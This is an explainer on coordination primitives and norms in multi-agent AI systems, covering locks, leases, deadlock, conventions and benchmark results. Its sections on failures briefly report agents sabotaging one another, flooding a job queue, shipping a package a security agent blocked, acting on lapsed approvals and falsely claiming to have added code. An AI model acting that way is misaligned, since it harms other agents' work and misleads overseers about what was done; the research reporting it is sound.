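# Coordination primitives and emergent norms in multi-agent AI systems

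## What are coordination primitives and norms?

A coordination primitive is a small, reusable operation that agents use to settle who may act on what, and when. Common examples are locks, leases, claims, holds and vetoes. Database designers have used locks since the 1970s because programs that share data can destroy one another's work if their access isn't controlled. Claims, holds and vetoes are closer to how office colleagues deal with one another. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence because developers run several AI agents on the same files, servers and tasks at once, and because agents have begun to make up such rules themselves.

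Computer science explains what such a rule guarantees, but philosophy and social science are better sources on why anyone would follow a rule that nothing enforces.

### What an agent can see

In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. On each turn, a control program gives the model a text containing the instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model generates more text, which may include a tool call. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, to do something outside the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The control program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and gives it all back to the model.

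The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. The agent relies only on this text and what the model learned in training. It observes its environment only when it makes a tool call, so if a file changes after the agent has read it, the agent has only the old contents until another call fetches the new ones.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that share data, bases its analysis on a distinction between what is local to an agent and the environment. An agent's context window and reasoning are local, and only that agent can alter them directly. Any agent can alter the environment, which includes each agent's mailbox because other agents can put messages into it. A read leaves the environment unchanged and a write changes it, so sending a message counts as a write.

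They also point to a difference in speed between databases and agents. A database transaction may finish in microseconds. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, but the model's reasoning between two calls takes seconds or minutes, so other agents can change a file several times between one agent's read and its write.

### A lost update, step by step

Suppose agents A and B share a file, utils.py, which contains two functions, parse_config and validate_input. A has to make parse_config faster, and B has to fix a bug in validate_input. Each agent reads the whole file and later writes the whole file back.

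1. A reads utils.py.
2. B reads utils.py and gets the same version.
3. Both models spend a minute or two generating their new versions.
4. A writes. The file now has the faster parse_config and the old, faulty validate_input.
5. B writes. The file now has the corrected validate_input and the old, slow parse_config.

A's work is gone. Both writes succeeded, and nothing in either agent's context window suggests a problem. This is a lost update, and Yang and colleagues use a very similar case to argue that many failures that developers blame on poor communication are really of this type. They apply a test from database theory called serializability, which requires the result to be one that the agents could have produced by working one after the other, in some order. If either agent had finished before the other started, the file would contain both improvements, so the file at step 5 fails the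 test. Each agent did its own job correctly, and the fault came from the overlap between them.

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until that agent releases it. If A takes the lock before step 1 and releases it after step 4, B cannot read the file until A's version is in place, so B adds its correction to A's version. The lock has to cover reading as well as writing. If each agent held it only while writing, the two writes would still happen in the order above, and A's edit would still be lost.

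A lease is a lock that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. If A crashes at step 3, B waits for the lease to expire and then starts. If A is only slow, however, it may still try to write after the lease expires.

The other primitives work through messages, which agents often post on a message board, a shared space that other agents can read. A claim is a public statement that an agent has taken a task or resource. For example, if A posts that it is editing utils.py, B picks other work. An owner is the agent whose right to change a resource or direct a task is accepted by the others. If A owns utils.py, B sends its correction to A, and A makes both changes. A hold is a request or order not to take an action until further notice. A can put a hold on edits to utils.py before it starts, and B then waits to read the file until A lifts the hold. A veto is one party's right to stop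 a proposed action by objecting. If B announces before step 5 that it is about to write, A can object, and B then rereads the file and redoes its edit.

All this takes few resources, but the limits of the context window still apply. A claim or a hold reaches B only when B makes a tool call that reads it. If A posts a hold while B's model is generating its new version, B can't see the hold and may well write that version before reading it.

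### Safety and liveness

When agents share a file, one may erase another's work, or one may never get its turn. Leslie Lamport named the guarantees against these failures "safety" and "liveness" in his 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property guarantees that something bad never happens, and a liveness property guarantees that something good eventually happens. For utils.py, the safety property might be that no agent overwrites an edit it has not read, and the liveness property might be that every agent that needs to edit the file eventually does.

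The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (for a run that ends, the last state repeats for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Write σ for a whole run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β.
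- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. In the example, it happens at step 5, when B overwrites an edit it has not read. Restoring A's work from a backup does not change the fact that this happened. No finite record of waiting can prove a breach of liveness, because however long B has waited, it may still get its turn. Setting a deadline avoids this practical difficulty. "Every agent gets its turn within ten minutes" is a safety property by the definition above, because after ten minutes we can tell whether it has been breached.

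Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which is a good reason to check any proposed coordination rule for both. A system in which nobody may ever write to utils.py is safe, in that it loses no updates, but it isn't live, because no agent can ever make a change to the file. A lock has the same effect if its holder crashes, and so does a hold if its author stops running and the other agents keep respecting it. A veto held by an agent that objects to everything is not much better. Leases have an expiry date to restore liveness.

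### Advisory and enforced rules

So far the example has assumed that B respects the lock, the claim or the hold. An advisory rule works only if agents respect it, while the system applies an enforced rule whatever they do.

Primitives with the same name can be enforced by the system or depend on agents' cooperation. Many file systems offer advisory locks, which let a program check whether another program holds the lock but don't stop it from writing if it never checks. The same lock becomes enforced if the file server refuses every write from an agent that does not hold it. Similarly, a veto can be a request not to make a change, or a setting that blocks any change a certain agent has not approved.

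An instruction in an agent's prompt to check for other agents' edits is advisory. Yang and colleagues call its guarantees limited and brittle because they depend on how well the model follows instructions and what it happened to learn about concurrency in training. They also say that agents that have to manage their own locks need much more capable models than agents whose system manages locks for them.

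That is a strong case for enforcing rules wherever possible. But enforcement needs a gate through which every action passes, and much of what agents share has no such gate. Yang and colleagues themselves count outside services and commitments in natural language among the shared resources. If A promises to test B's patch before anyone installs it, no file server can stop A from breaking that promise. Advisory rules can cover such cases, and agents sometimes follow them even under pressure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On the unsanctioned message board of July 2026, one agent saw that many others were breaking a hold and kept to it anyway.

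### Convention, norm and protocol

Long before there were AI agents, people asked why anyone would follow a rule that nothing enforces. The answer depends on the kind of rule. As a running example, suppose that agents on a message board begin every question with Q_, every reply with R_ and every urgent message with URG_.

The scheme may be a convention: a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. The classic account is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which the parties want to match one another and have more than one way of doing so. Let A and B each choose between Q_ and ASK_ as the mark of a question, and let each search the board only for the mark it uses itself. The payoffs (A's first, then B's)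 are:

| | B uses Q_ | B uses ASK_ |
|---|---|---|
| A uses Q_ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses ASK_ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either mark works. Once both agents use Q_, each would lose by changing alone. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium.

Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, requires more than an equilibrium. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do, and the same preference would have held for some alternative regularity. This last condition makes conventions arbitrary. ASK_, for example, would have worked as well. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows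 it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone".

An agent that labels its questions ASK_ on a board where the other agents use Q_ does nothing blameworthy. The only penalty is that its questions go unanswered. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), makes the same point with a trader on the floor of a stock exchange who gets the hand signals wrong and fails to trade, though nobody condemns her.

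If messages with the prefix URG_, which marks them as urgent, get the quickest answers, each agent does better by adding it to all its own messages. Once every agent does so, the prefix is useless. A rule against marking ordinary messages as urgent therefore requires agents to give up quicker answers to those messages. Such a rule is a norm, which is a shared rule about what agents ought to do that draws criticism or a sanction when broken.

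Bicchieri defines a social norm more narrowly. The rule must apply to a "mixed-motive" situation, where interests conflict but all could gain from restraint. Enough members of the group must know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Those others may also be willing to punish violations, but her account doesn't require this, because some people will follow a rule if they simply see others' expectations as legitimate.

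In her account, a norm also changes the problem agents face. Without one, a selfish agent ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma. It most prefers to exaggerate while the others are honest, followed by everyone being honest, everyone exaggerating, and being the only honest one. An agent that follows the norm ranks everyone being honest first, everyone exaggerating second, exaggerating alone third, and being the only honest one last. Its best choice is then always to do what the others do, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. The change lasts only as long as the expectations do, and agents who come to believe that everyone else exaggerates go back to exaggerating.

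A convention exists only while people follow it, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense can exist even if nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they expected others to. She admits that the distinction blurs in real cases. When breaking a convention starts to harm other people, she expects the convention to become a norm, and she gives the example of a reckless driver. Similarly, an agent that labels its replies as questions on a message board wastes the time of everyone who opens them, so complaints would not be surprising.

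Lewis had similarly argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach those they see acting against both their own preferences and everyone else's. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a tendency is not enough, because a convention sets out what people should do from the start, and Lewis's definition omits this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open. Little in the study of AI agents depends on settling it, as long as researchers distinguish an agent that gets no reply from one that the other agents rebuke.

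A harder problem is that both definitions refer to expectations and preferences, and it is doubtful whether a language model has any. Bicchieri's account of people offers a way around this. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show in what someone would do if circumstances were different. Researchers can apply the same test to agents by changing what an agent sees the others doing and observing whether its behaviour changes too. The test can also identify shared behaviour that isn't a convention. A thousand copies of one model may all write Q_ merely because their training inclines them to. If each would still write Q_ on a board full of ASK_, they share a habit rather than a convention, just as people in a cold city all wear coats in winter whatever their neighbours do.

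Finally, the scheme may be a protocol, which explicitly specifies the permitted messages and actions, their order and their effects. A designer might specify that a question consists of Q_, the sender's name and a number, that a reply must carry the number of the question it answers, and that a question is closed once its sender has accepted a reply. A protocol can also settle things that a habit of writing Q_ leaves open, such as what happens if two replies arrive at once. Unlike protocols, the norms that most interest social scientists emerge from people's interactions without planning or design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*.

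A written protocol is enforced if the board's software rejects messages in the wrong form. If the designer only puts the specification in each agent's prompt, the protocol is advisory, and whether agents comply depends again on how well they follow instructions and on what they see the others do.

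## What goes wrong when AI agents share work without coordination?

The lost update in utils.py involved two agents and one file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 80 agents worked on one piece of software. Anthropic ran the experiment on five of its own Claude models.

### Eighty agents build a game

Each swarm of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic varied the model, the number of agents (from 10 to 80) and the prompt. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

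In a repository of this kind, an agent makes its changes on a branch, a separate, named line of work. It opens a pull request to propose merging those changes into the main version. If two pull requests change the same lines, the software reports a conflict instead of silently discarding one of them. This prevents some lost updates, but the work reaches the game only if an agent resolves the conflict.

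Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end, and a quantity it calls code sharing. Let p be the fraction of a file that a given agent wrote. For that agent and file, code sharing is 1 − p, the fraction that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average over its files, weighted by p:

code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores (0 + 0.09) / 1.1, or about 0.08. If it had written half of each, it would score 0.5. So a few small edits to other agents' files barely change the score of an agent that works mostly alone.

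| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Small fraction merged; 80 agents opened 876 and closed few | Agents committed code to the same files, but most of it never merged |
| Opus 4.6 | Small fraction merged; 80 agents opened 980 and closed few | As for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | Most merged | Low |
| Mythos Preview | Most merged | Low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Relatively high |

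The fraction of pull requests that were merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts because each kept mostly to its own files. This prevents edits from colliding, but the code can still be incompatible. One agent's combat code and another's inventory code can merge cleanly even if they set different damage values for the same sword. Agents that stay out of one another's files also don't fix one another's bugs or improve one another's designs, which is much of what programmers gain from working together. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its work while sharing files to a relatively large extent, though Anthropic's caption describes code sharing as low for all the models.

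The games were bad regardless of the prompt. They didn't run at human speed, had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. The games also show that a high merge rate is weak evidence of good teamwork, because it doesn't measure whether the parts work together.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two agents different features to add to the same code, letting them exchange messages, then merging the results and running tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These models are about a year old, so the rates may well be out of date.

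The more lasting result is that messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but made no significant difference to task success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by separating spatial coordination (who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (what the code should do). In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, and the task failed. High file ownership in Anthropic's swarms likewise solved only the spatial problem.

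### The symmetry problem

Agents did well by making the same choice with the labels Q_ and ASK_, but they usually need to make different choices when they pick a task, a branch name or a time to use a server. Copies of one model are bad at this because they have the same training, and if they also have the same prompt and have seen the same things, almost nothing makes them act differently. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started all the agents at the same time, and 18 out of 30 chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop".

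Identical agents that follow the same rule without randomness, start in the same state, see the same things and act at the same moment must all take the same action. If the environment treats them alike, they end up in the same state again and keep acting identically. A cleverer rule doesn't help as long as every agent follows it. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents arranged in a ring try not to pick the same colour as their neighbours, leaves out deterministic greedy algorithms because they provably fail in such rings.

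Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so their copies can diverge, but the branch names suggest that this may not be enough. Predicting one another may not solve the problem either. *Theory of Scene* (2026) argues that when an agent choosing between equally good options predicts a copy of itself, it learns only that the copy is also undecided. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) got a more encouraging result. They seated five copies of a model in a ring where each needed two forks to eat and shared one with each neighbour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of five models, deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Telling it to reason about the others' moves reduced this to 5%. Telling odd- and even-numbered agents to start with forks on opposite sides reduced it to zero, but with only 20 runs for each prompt, the difference between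 5% and zero means little.

Symmetry is especially costly when agents share something with limited capacity. Suppose that N agents each decide whether to use a system that has room for C of them. If each independently does so with probability p = C/N, the number of users averages C and has variance Np(1 − p). *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes this as safe, in the sense that the rate of overload is predictable. Agents that reason in similar ways from the same history, however, make correlated decisions. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the variance becomes

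Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 agents and 20 places, the standard deviation of demand is 4 if the agents decide independently and about 28 if the correlation between their decisions (ρ) is 0.5. Average demand is 20 in both cases, but when decisions are correlated, the system is often nearly empty or badly overloaded.

When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth, the agents severely overloaded it. They had no other means of coordinating, and they soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't report the number of agents or the system's capacity, so we can't tell how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed.

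Anthropic presents the queue as a failure from conformity, but I would not put all of it down to symmetry.

 

An agent improves its chances by asking more often, whatever the others do, so quite different agents might have ended up doing the same. The queue is like the URG_ prefix in this way, since each agent also gains by overusing the prefix.

Being able to communicate doesn't by itself stop agents from duplicating work. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each build something impressive, over half built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or self-hosting compilers (which can compile their own code), although they could message one another. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models, but it still expects agents that face the same situation to behave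 much more alike than people would.

### A search that needed little coordination

Sharing work went much better when the agents hardly depended on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code. With Mythos Preview, the agents sharing a forum found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

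The swarm's 13-fold lead in total finds overstates its advantage, because it used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and could search more directories. It used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the swarm made about 9.9 finds and the independent agents made 3.2, a threefold difference. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were also outside the core directories, where Anthropic had not allowed the independent agents to search. Without those finds, the swarm's rate falls to about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

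This last correction may underrate the swarm because it still counts the tokens spent outside the core directories. The freedom to search wherever bugs seemed easiest to find may also be one of the benefits of working this way. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, so each method found some that the other missed. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the forum from that of letting agents choose where to look. A fairer test would give independent agents the same directories and the same number of tokens.

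Poor coordination could do little harm in the bug search in any case. An agent that misses a bug does not break another agent's work, and two agents that find the same bug waste only some effort. In the game, one agent's change could make another agent's change unusable.

### Taxonomies of failure

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and called the result MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

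- Specification and system design, for example when an agent disobeys its task or its role.
- Misalignment between agents, for example when an agent withholds information or ignores what another has told it.
- Verification and termination, for example when agents stop too early or don't check the result properly.

The frequencies of the failure modes differ between revisions of MAST. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks against some of the modes, omits the frequencies for this reason. The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied also ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so the list of modes is likely to remain accurate for longer than the percentages.

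*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) tested how much MAST covers. Li and colleagues extracted 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub, sorted them into 65 types and looked for a MAST counterpart to each type. They found none for 63% of the failures. When they inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, though this inspection agreed with the matching by type on only 36 of the 50. Much of the gap arises because they included single agents, broken tools and outside services that had changed or gone down. They grant that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Their result is a good reason not to blame coordination for every failure of a multi-agent system, but it doesn't show that MAST describes coordination badly.

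A more direct revision comes from Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*. MAST mostly concerns agents that work for one person or organisation. They studied agents that work for different ones, such as a buyer and a seller, and that can't see one another's files. From more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they derived 20 failure modes. Several concern the matters that coordination primitives are supposed to settle:

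- Lead agents often submitted their work before the agents they had asked for help replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
- Some agents acted on approvals that had lapsed.
- In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package BLOCK, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that whether agents contacted one another depended mainly on the wording of the task. Agents asked for a missing document if the prompt said another agent held it. Otherwise, they often ignored the directory of available agents and reported that nobody had provided the document. The researchers also found no case of an agent checking another's factual claim against a source. They relied on automated tagging with human checks and claim only that these failures occur, not how often.

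Taxonomies built from failed runs also can't show whether the same problems occur in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit, since it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore one another just as often in successful runs, that behavior may not be what caused the failures.

### Which failures could a primitive prevent?

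Coordination primitives are most promising when agents conflict over who acts and when. If agents had to claim a file before editing it, fewer of their pull requests would conflict. A repository that refuses to create a second branch with the same name would break ties even between identical agents, because one request has to arrive first. The job queue needed a system-enforced limit on how often each agent could make requests, since an agent that held back on its own would lose its place to the others. If approvals expired like leases and the system checked the date, agents could not use old ones. An enforced veto would have stopped the malicious package. Anthropic did not try these remedies on its swarms, so we can only infer how well they would have worked.

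Submitting work too early is harder to prevent. A hold could make the lead agent wait for replies, but it would still need a time limit because an agent may never answer.

Other failures come from poor judgement about what to do. A lock would not have made the games enjoyable or led two programmers' agents to discuss the right values. Locks also can't reconcile incompatible instructions. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite one server's software in three different languages, they sabotaged one another, and a lock would only have determined which agent rewrote it first.

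However, the system can sometimes make up for agents' poor judgement by requiring verification. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, verification happened only where the protocol required it, for example through an automatic comparison that rejected mismatched results. Agents' promises need to be verified too. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of them to agents that did not do what they had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate branch and could not see that the check was missing. A claim on those lines would have kept the partner from editing them, but only a test of the merged code would have revealed the missing work.

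## How do locks and leases work when the holder is an AI agent?

A lock is meant to keep two agents from using the same resource at once, which is called mutual exclusion. A separate program, the lock service, usually records which agent holds each lock. An agent requests a lock from the service, waits if another agent holds it, and tells the service when it has finished.

How reliable a lock has to be depends on what happens if it fails. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, separates locks for efficiency from locks for correctness. An efficiency lock might stop two agents from searching the same directory for bugs, and if it fails, they waste some tokens. Kleppmann recommends a simple lock for this purpose, even though it will occasionally fail. A lock that works most of the time isn't good enough for correctness, such as when two agents may corrupt a database by changing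 it at once.

### Shared and exclusive locks

Agents that only read a file can't interfere with one another, so lock services offer two kinds of lock. Several agents can hold a shared lock on a file at once, but it only allows them to read. An exclusive lock also allows writing, and the service grants it only when no other agent holds a lock of either kind on that file.

These two kinds were already conventional when Gray, Lorie and colleagues (1976) asked, in *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base*, how much a single lock should cover. If agents A and B each lock all of utils.py, one has to wait, even though they are changing different functions. If each locks only its own function, they can work at the same time, as long as each writes back only that function. But then an agent that edits 40 functions needs 40 locks, and the lock service has to track them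 all. Gray and colleagues proposed a protocol that lets some programs lock large units while others lock small ones.

### Two-phase locking

When a task covers several files, locking each file only during its own edit isn't enough. Suppose settings.py and README.md both give a server's port number and have to agree. Agent A has to change the number to 9000, and agent B has to change it to 9100.

1. A locks settings.py, writes 9000 and releases the file.
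2. B locks settings.py, writes 9100 and releases the file.
3. B locks README.md, writes 9100 and releases the file.
4. A locks README.md, writes 9000 and releases the file.

Now settings.py gives 9100 and README.md gives 9000. No two agents ever held the same file at once, so every lock worked. But if either agent had finished before the other started, the files would agree.

*The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) showed that consistency also requires that a program not request a new lock after releasing any lock. Each program therefore has one phase for collecting locks and another for releasing them, which is why the method is called two-phase locking. In the example, A would have to lock README.md before releasing settings.py, so B could not get to README.md first.

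This works in general because the agents can be ordered by when each gets its last lock. Suppose that A and B need conflicting locks on a file and A gets its lock first. A must release the file before B can lock it, and A requests no locks after that release, so A gets its last lock before B locks the file. B's last lock is either that one or a later one, so A comes before B in the order. The same argument covers every file over which two agents conflict, so the result is the same as if the agents had run one after another in this order.

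Eswaran and colleagues also noticed that an agent may need to lock something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose agent A renames parse_config in every file that calls it, while agent B creates a new file that calls the old name. A could not have locked that file. They proposed a predicate lock, which covers everything that fits a description, such as "all files that call parse_config".

### Deadlock

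Two-phase locking makes agents hold some locks while they wait for others, which can stop them from making progress. For example, if agent A locks utils.py to move a function from it to main.py, and agent B locks main.py to move a different function to utils.py, each agent will wait for the lock the other holds.

1. A locks utils.py.
2. B locks main.py.
3. A requests main.py and waits for B to release it.
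4. B requests utils.py and waits for A to release it.

Neither agent will ever continue. In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that all have to hold for this to happen:

- Mutual exclusion: agents need exclusive control of the resources.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from its holder.
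- Circular wait: each agent in a circle holds something that another agent in the circle is waiting for.

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. Agents that write still need mutual exclusion, but Coffman and colleagues describe three methods, which they credit to Havender, that each remove one of the other conditions. In one, an agent requests all its locks at once and starts only when it has them all, though it may then block files long before it needs them. In another, it releases all its locks whenever the service refuses a request, and tries again later. Other agents may change the files in the meantime, which may waste much of a language-model agent's reasoning about them.

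The third method is a fixed acquisition order. Suppose all agents must lock files in alphabetical order. Both A and B now request main.py first. If A gets it, B waits without holding anything. A then locks utils.py, finishes its work and releases both files, so B can start.

This works for any number of agents and files. If each file is numbered by its place in the fixed order, an agent only waits for a file with a higher number than any it holds. In a circle of waiting agents, the first would be waiting for a file held by the second, the second for a higher-numbered file held by the third, and so on. The last agent would be waiting for a file held by the first, and that file would have a higher number than the one the first agent was waiting for, which breaks the rule.

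An agent can follow the order easily only if it knows in advance which files it will need. If it has locked utils.py and then finds it must also edit main.py, it has to release utils.py, lock both files in the right order and read utils.py again. Coding agents often run into this because they work out their plans as they go.

Two agents can also deadlock over a single file. A and B both take shared locks on utils.py to read it, and both then decide to edit it. Each requests an exclusive lock and waits for the other to release its shared lock. Ordering the files doesn't help. An agent that might edit a file can avoid the problem by taking an exclusive lock before it reads, but this blocks agents that only want to read.

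A system can also detect deadlocks instead of preventing them. Coffman and colleagues draw an arrow from each resource an agent holds to each resource it is waiting for. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a cycle of arrows means a deadlock. The simplest way out is to stop one or more of the agents and release their locks. A database can undo whatever a stopped program has written, but an agent may already have changed a running server or sent an email. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that the system cannot roll back such effects. On ten high-conflict workloads, they measured 0.81 deadlocks per trial under two-phase locking, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have by working one at a time.

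### The dining philosophers test

DPBench, a test by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, is based on the dining philosophers, the standard puzzle about deadlock. Five agents share forks, and if they all pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and waits for another.

At each of up to 30 steps, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. After a meal, both forks return to the table automatically. Without any communication, the deadlock rates were:

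| Agent | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 when all agents act at once runs from 11% to 47% and overlaps the interval for random moves.

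Letting the agents talk helped only when they had several rounds of messages before each move. With one round, Gemini still deadlocked in 87% of runs, and Llama's rate went from 77% to 93%, though the intervals overlap. With three rounds, Gemini deadlocked in none of 20 runs, and with five rounds it deadlocked in one. A likely reason is that in a single round all the agents announce their plans simultaneously, so none can respond to another's plan before acting. More rounds let them settle on different roles, though only 76% of moves after three rounds matched what the agent had announced. Giving Gemini a record of the last three or five steps, with no extra communication, made no detectable difference.

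Three rounds of discussion also took four to five times as many model calls, whereas the rule that odd- and even-numbered agents reach for opposite sides first took one paragraph in the prompt. That rule amounts to a fixed acquisition order. Even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. If the philosophers are numbered from 0 to 4 and each fork has the number of the philosopher on whose right it lies, every philosopher takes their two forks in the order they appear in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Philosopher 2, for instance, takes fork 2 before fork 1.

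A fixed order prevents deadlock but doesn't guarantee fair shares. Gemini agents with this rule ate more than those that held three rounds of discussion (0.73 meals per step for the group, compared with 0.56), and their total was the same in all 20 runs. But they shared the meals less evenly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, compared with 0.69 after discussion.

DPBench defines "deadlock" more loosely than Coffman and colleagues do. It counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are in use and no agent has two, even though any agent could still put its fork down. It also counts runs that reach the step limit before every agent has eaten enough. This second rule explains why Claude Opus 4.5 did no better when agents took turns. In the deadlocked runs, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini in successful runs. Claude's runs reached the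 step limit, which is a liveness failure but not a circular wait.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested the longer discussions and the special prompts only on Gemini. The fixed order is the one remedy that doesn't need much further testing, because the proof covers any agent that follows it. It is still uncertain how reliably an agent will follow it in a long task, where the rule is one instruction among many.

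### Silent holders and leases

If an agent crashes while holding a lock, the lock should be taken away, but other agents can't be sure that it has crashed. Suppose that B asks A whether it is still working on utils.py and gets no reply. A may have stopped, its model may be in the middle of a long call, or the network may have delayed the question or the answer. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. However long B waits without a reply, it can't tell whether A has crashed or is just slow.

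A failure detector is a program that judges whether another program has failed. The usual kind waits a fixed time to hear from the other program and then assumes it has failed, which Kleppmann describes as just a guess. If B wrongly assumes that A has failed, both may edit the file, which violates safety. B could avoid this by never guessing, but then it may wait forever, which violates liveness.

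With a lease, B can just wait for the expiry time, without finding out whether A is alive. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a lease of, say, 10 seconds could reread its copy during that time without checking with the server. Before anyone else could change the file, the server needed approval from every workstation with a lease on it. If one didn't answer, the server waited for its lease to run out, so a crashed workstation could delay other people's changes by at most 10 seconds.

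The length of a lease is a compromise. A long lease means a long wait after a crash. It also blocks others when the holder no longer needs the file. A short lease has to be renewed more often. Gray and Cheriton worked out how much this matters for their workstations. If a workstation reads a file R times a second on average and its lease lasts t seconds, it contacts the server once for every 1 + Rt reads. In the system they measured, R was 0.864, which gives:

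| Lease | Share of reads that need a check | Longest wait after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| 10 seconds | About 10% | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | About 2% | 60 seconds |

A 10-second lease removes about 90% of the checks, and extending it to 60 seconds removes only about 8% more. Gray and Cheriton concluded that about 10 seconds was a good choice for files like theirs.

An agent that calls a model between reading a file and writing it may also lose its lease before it finishes. A 10-second lease will expire during a 90-second model call unless something renews it. A two-hour lease outlasts the call, but if the agent crashes after one minute, other agents that need the file must wait the remaining 119 minutes.

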